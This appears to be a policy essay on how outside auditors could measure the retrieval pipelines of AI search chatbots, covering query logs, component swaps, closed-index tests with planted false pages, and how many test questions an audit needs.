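Researchers can measure evidence recall, the share of relevant evidence a retriever finds, on a fixed collection of documents, as Chen and colleagues did in BrowseComp-Plus. They can also isolate the model's contribution by giving every model the same search tool. Cheng and colleagues did this with Brave Search in Google's FACTS tests because performance depends heavily on the tool.

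A search agent's pipeline is harder to give a single score, because its results depend on queries that keep changing. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model the same question twice on the same day, its queries overlapped by only 2.7% on average and its cited pages by 15%. An auditor could measure the index and ranking separately from the model by running the same saved queries every month. But that score might not predict an agent's accuracy, since Samuel and colleagues found that retrieval scores predicted report quality much less well when a pipeline searched repeatedly.

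Auditors can't substitute an ordinary search engine for a model's retrieval pipeline. Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's queries through Google and Bing, and 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30.

### What outsiders can already see

Outsiders can see more of the retrieval pipeline than the case for separate oversight suggests, though how much depends on the company. OpenAI's API, the interface developers use to reach its models, gave Chen and Koudas each query and a ranked list of sources. These showed that the model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Google's API gave them the queries and the sources used, but no ranked list. They couldn't replay Perplexity's searches at all.

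Results from an API may not apply to the product that most people use. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions about safety and social bias to the same OpenAI model through its API and through the ChatGPT website. With search on, only 4% of the pages cited for a question appeared in answers from both. Two API runs also have little in common, so some of that difference is ordinary variation, but outsiders still can't assume that the API's logs match what ChatGPT's users get.

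### Objections to separate oversight

Search agents write their own queries and choose their sources, so much of what looks like retrieval is the model's work. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT included a brand's name in its queries 67% of the time if its model would already have recommended the brand from memory, and 11% of the time otherwise. An auditor who saw only the results might blame the index for favouring famous brands. Recording the queries would let the auditor check. If a sensible query finds the right page and the model's query didn't, the model is at fault. If no sensible query finds it, the problem is in the index or the ranking. The model's role in retrieval is therefore a good reason not to assign blame from search results alone, but it doesn't rule out measuring retrieval.

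Another objection is that the harm comes from false answers rather than from individual components. A poor index does little harm if the model notices the problem and declines to answer. This is a good reason to hold the chatbot's provider responsible for the whole answer. But checking only the answer often doesn't show what needs fixing, and it may not cover a company that sells search results to many chatbots and has no users of its own.

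The most serious political objection is that a government with the power to decide which sources are reliable can use it to suppress its critics. China's rules on accuracy are already part of a system of censorship. Private ratings don't fully solve the problem. Vykopal and colleagues, who relied mostly on Media Bias/Fact Check, classed 71.4% of GPT-5's rated sources as credible and 2.0% as having low credibility. Just over a quarter were in neither group, so a regulator that required a minimum share of credible sources could change a company's result by reclassifying those sources.

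Auditors can avoid rating publishers by asking the system questions that a single document settles, such as a county's fee schedule or a court's judgment. They then only have to check whether the system found that document. This doesn't work for disputed claims, such as those about a war, so auditors could publish those results under several lists of publisher ratings, without a legal minimum.

Disclosure can also help manipulators, as Google told the CMA. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same website, those whose titles better matched users' questions were cited more often, and a propagandist can use that finding as easily as an honest publisher. But Chen and Koudas learned this without privileged access, so secrecy gives limited protection. Çetin and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure that still protects security and legitimate business interests, along with structured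 access for independent researchers. Vetted auditors could read the detailed logs and publish only overall rates, although the public would have to trust the auditors.

### Three ways to audit

One audit design checks only the final answers. It needs no cooperation from the company and measures what users receive. NewsGuard uses it, and so does OpenAI when it reports the share of false claims in its models' answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three AI models to check 11,943 claims by Gemini against the YouTube videos it cited, without seeing how Gemini had chosen the videos. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) is a similar study of answers about baby care and pregnancy. Encarnación and colleagues also want repeated tests of the product people use. However, auditors who see only the answers often have to guess the cause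 of an error.

The CMA's fair ranking requirement comes closest to overseeing retrieval alone, because it covers how Google ranks pages and not whether its AI answers are true. Promptwatch's tracking of cited sites is a commercial example. A weakness of this approach is that the same ranking can affect two models differently. Chen and Koudas gave models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied the order. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of its answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position. Moving a false page to the top could therefore do more harm in ChatGPT than in Gemini, but both cases would get the same score in an audit of the ranking.

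One option is to oversee both models and retrieval pipelines by testing them in different combinations, which shows auditors what each contributes. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus for comparisons of this kind. Google's FACTS tests change only the model and keep the search tool the same. Çetin and colleagues favour overseeing models before release and deployed systems afterwards, but they don't propose swapping components, and none of the EU, British or Chinese rules on AI answers requires it.

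Suppose a company updates both its index and its model between two audits. The table shows invented rates of false answers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | 5% | 3% |
| New index | 8% | 5% |

An audit of final answers would find a false-answer rate of 5% both times. The swaps show that the new index raised that rate by three points with the old model and two with the new one, but the better model offset the increase. With the new model and the old index, users would have had a rate of 3%.

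This design gives the best evidence, but the company has to keep its old model and a searchable copy of part of its old index. Saved search results aren't enough, because the new model will write different queries. One regulator could require the swaps and still hold the chatbot's provider responsible for the answer, so they don't require a separate regulator for retrieval.

### What the audit should record

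Auditors need a log of each test question. For the question about the county's mattress fee, it would look like this:

| The log records | Auditors can check |
|---|---|
| Every query | Whether the model searched for the right county and year |
| The ranked results | Whether the retriever returned the fee schedule, and how high it ranked |
| Pages opened, with the text the model received | Whether the model read the schedule, and whether the copy was current |
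| Citations | Whether the cited pages appear in the log and support the answer |

If the schedule is missing from the results, auditors also need to look up its address in the index to learn whether the page was absent or only ranked too low. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) also recommends reporting the dates, the user's location, the product mode, the search setting and any use of cached results for repeated tests. Its data for June 4 and 5 were exact duplicates, which shows that results from different days may not be independent observations.

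Auditors can use these logs to calculate four measures. The first is evidence recall, the share of useful documents that the pipeline retrieves. Nobody knows every useful page on the live web, so auditors should use questions that known documents can answer.

A source's reliability depends on who published it and what they stand to gain. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. The review may be accurate and the citation may support the answer, but a user could mistake the recommendation for independent advice.

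Support for cited claims is a measure of groundedness, so auditors should report it alongside source reliability.

Change over time compares the set of pages *A* that the system retrieved in one round with the set *B* from a later round:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap between two sets of retrieved pages is the number of pages in both sets divided by the number in either. Auditors have to repeat questions on the same day because *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found that the same prompt can retrieve different sources within a day. If same-day runs overlap by 15% and runs a month apart overlap by 9%, the month accounts for a drop of only six percentage points.

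Reading the logs is slow, since the failed searches that Liang and colleagues studied averaged 65,100 tokens, or around 50,000 words. Their best automated auditor, which used GPT-5.5, identified the exact step where the search went wrong in only 44.9% of cases. Its diagnoses were still useful. When the researchers restarted Kimi K2.6's failed searches from the step their auditor had picked, with its advice on what to change, 17.4% ended in a correct answer, compared with 9.4% when they started again from scratch. For routine audits, a simpler check is to search the retrieved text for the correct answer. If the answer is there, auditors can examine how the model used it before they blame the index.

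### Safe tests with planted claims

Auditors should also test how easily a planted document changes an answer, but publishing false pages on the open web could mislead people, and such pages can be hard to withdraw. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tracked 27 test articles on ten AI search platforms and deleted them after 11 days. Several platforms still cited them over the next four days, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao still cited articles about an invented concept.

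A company can avoid this by using a closed index. It copies part of its index to a separate server, adds false pages about invented products or places, and connects only a test version of the chatbot. Auditors then measure how often the retriever returns a planted page and how often the model repeats the page's false claim after receiving it. Halving either rate would halve the number of false answers that planted pages cause, so the company can choose the cheaper fix.

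The auditors should vary the number of planted pages and include corrections for some of the claims, since chatbots do much better when a correction exists. A closed index can't show how easily a manipulator would get a page crawled and highly ranked on the live web. The retrieval rate will depend on how many links and how much of a reputation the auditors give the invented websites.

### How many questions does an audit need?

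Cost is the most practical objection to regular audits, because false answers are rare enough that detecting a rise takes a large sample. Suppose that the rate of false answers rises from 5% to 8%. The auditors want at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). With a fresh random sample of questions in each round, the number per round is:

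$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p₁* is 0.05 and *p₂* is 0.08. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The result is:

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.0475+0.0736)}{0.0009}\approx 1{,}055$$

An overall rate of false answers can hide a serious failure in one language and topic. Six languages and five topics make 30 combinations. If each had the same number of questions, a rise in false answers about Hindi local news from 5% to 35% would raise the overall rate by only one percentage point, with nothing else changed.

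The auditors would need 31,650 questions a month for each chatbot to detect a rise from 5% to 8% in every combination. If a person took ten minutes to check each answer, the checking would take 5,275 hours, the monthly workload of about 33 full-time staff. The auditors would also get one or two false alarms a month on average, because each of the 30 comparisons has a 5% chance of one. A stricter threshold would avoid most of these but roughly double the number of questions needed.

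Automated grading is cheaper, but its mistakes make a real change harder to detect. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* cites earlier research that found a correlation of only 0.62 between human and automated grades. If an automated grader catches 90% of false answers and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, a rise in the share of false answers from 5% to 8% would appear as one from 9.25% to 11.8%. Detecting it would take about 2,270 questions per round instead of 1,055.

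Measuring evidence recall also requires finding the right documents in advance. Preparing 1,055 questions as hard as those in BrowseComp-Plus would take more than 500 hours at the rate Chen and colleagues' annotators worked.

Auditors need fewer questions if they reuse them, because they can compare each answer with the previous answer to the same question. If 4.5% of questions changed from true answers to false ones and 1.5% changed the other way, about 520 questions would be enough to detect the overall drop of 3 percentage points. But companies could tune their systems to a fixed set of questions, and questions about the news go out of date.

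Another way to save money is to fully test two or three combinations of language and topic each month, so that each gets tested once a year. That would take about 2,640 questions a month instead of 31,650, but a failure in one combination could go unnoticed for nearly a year.
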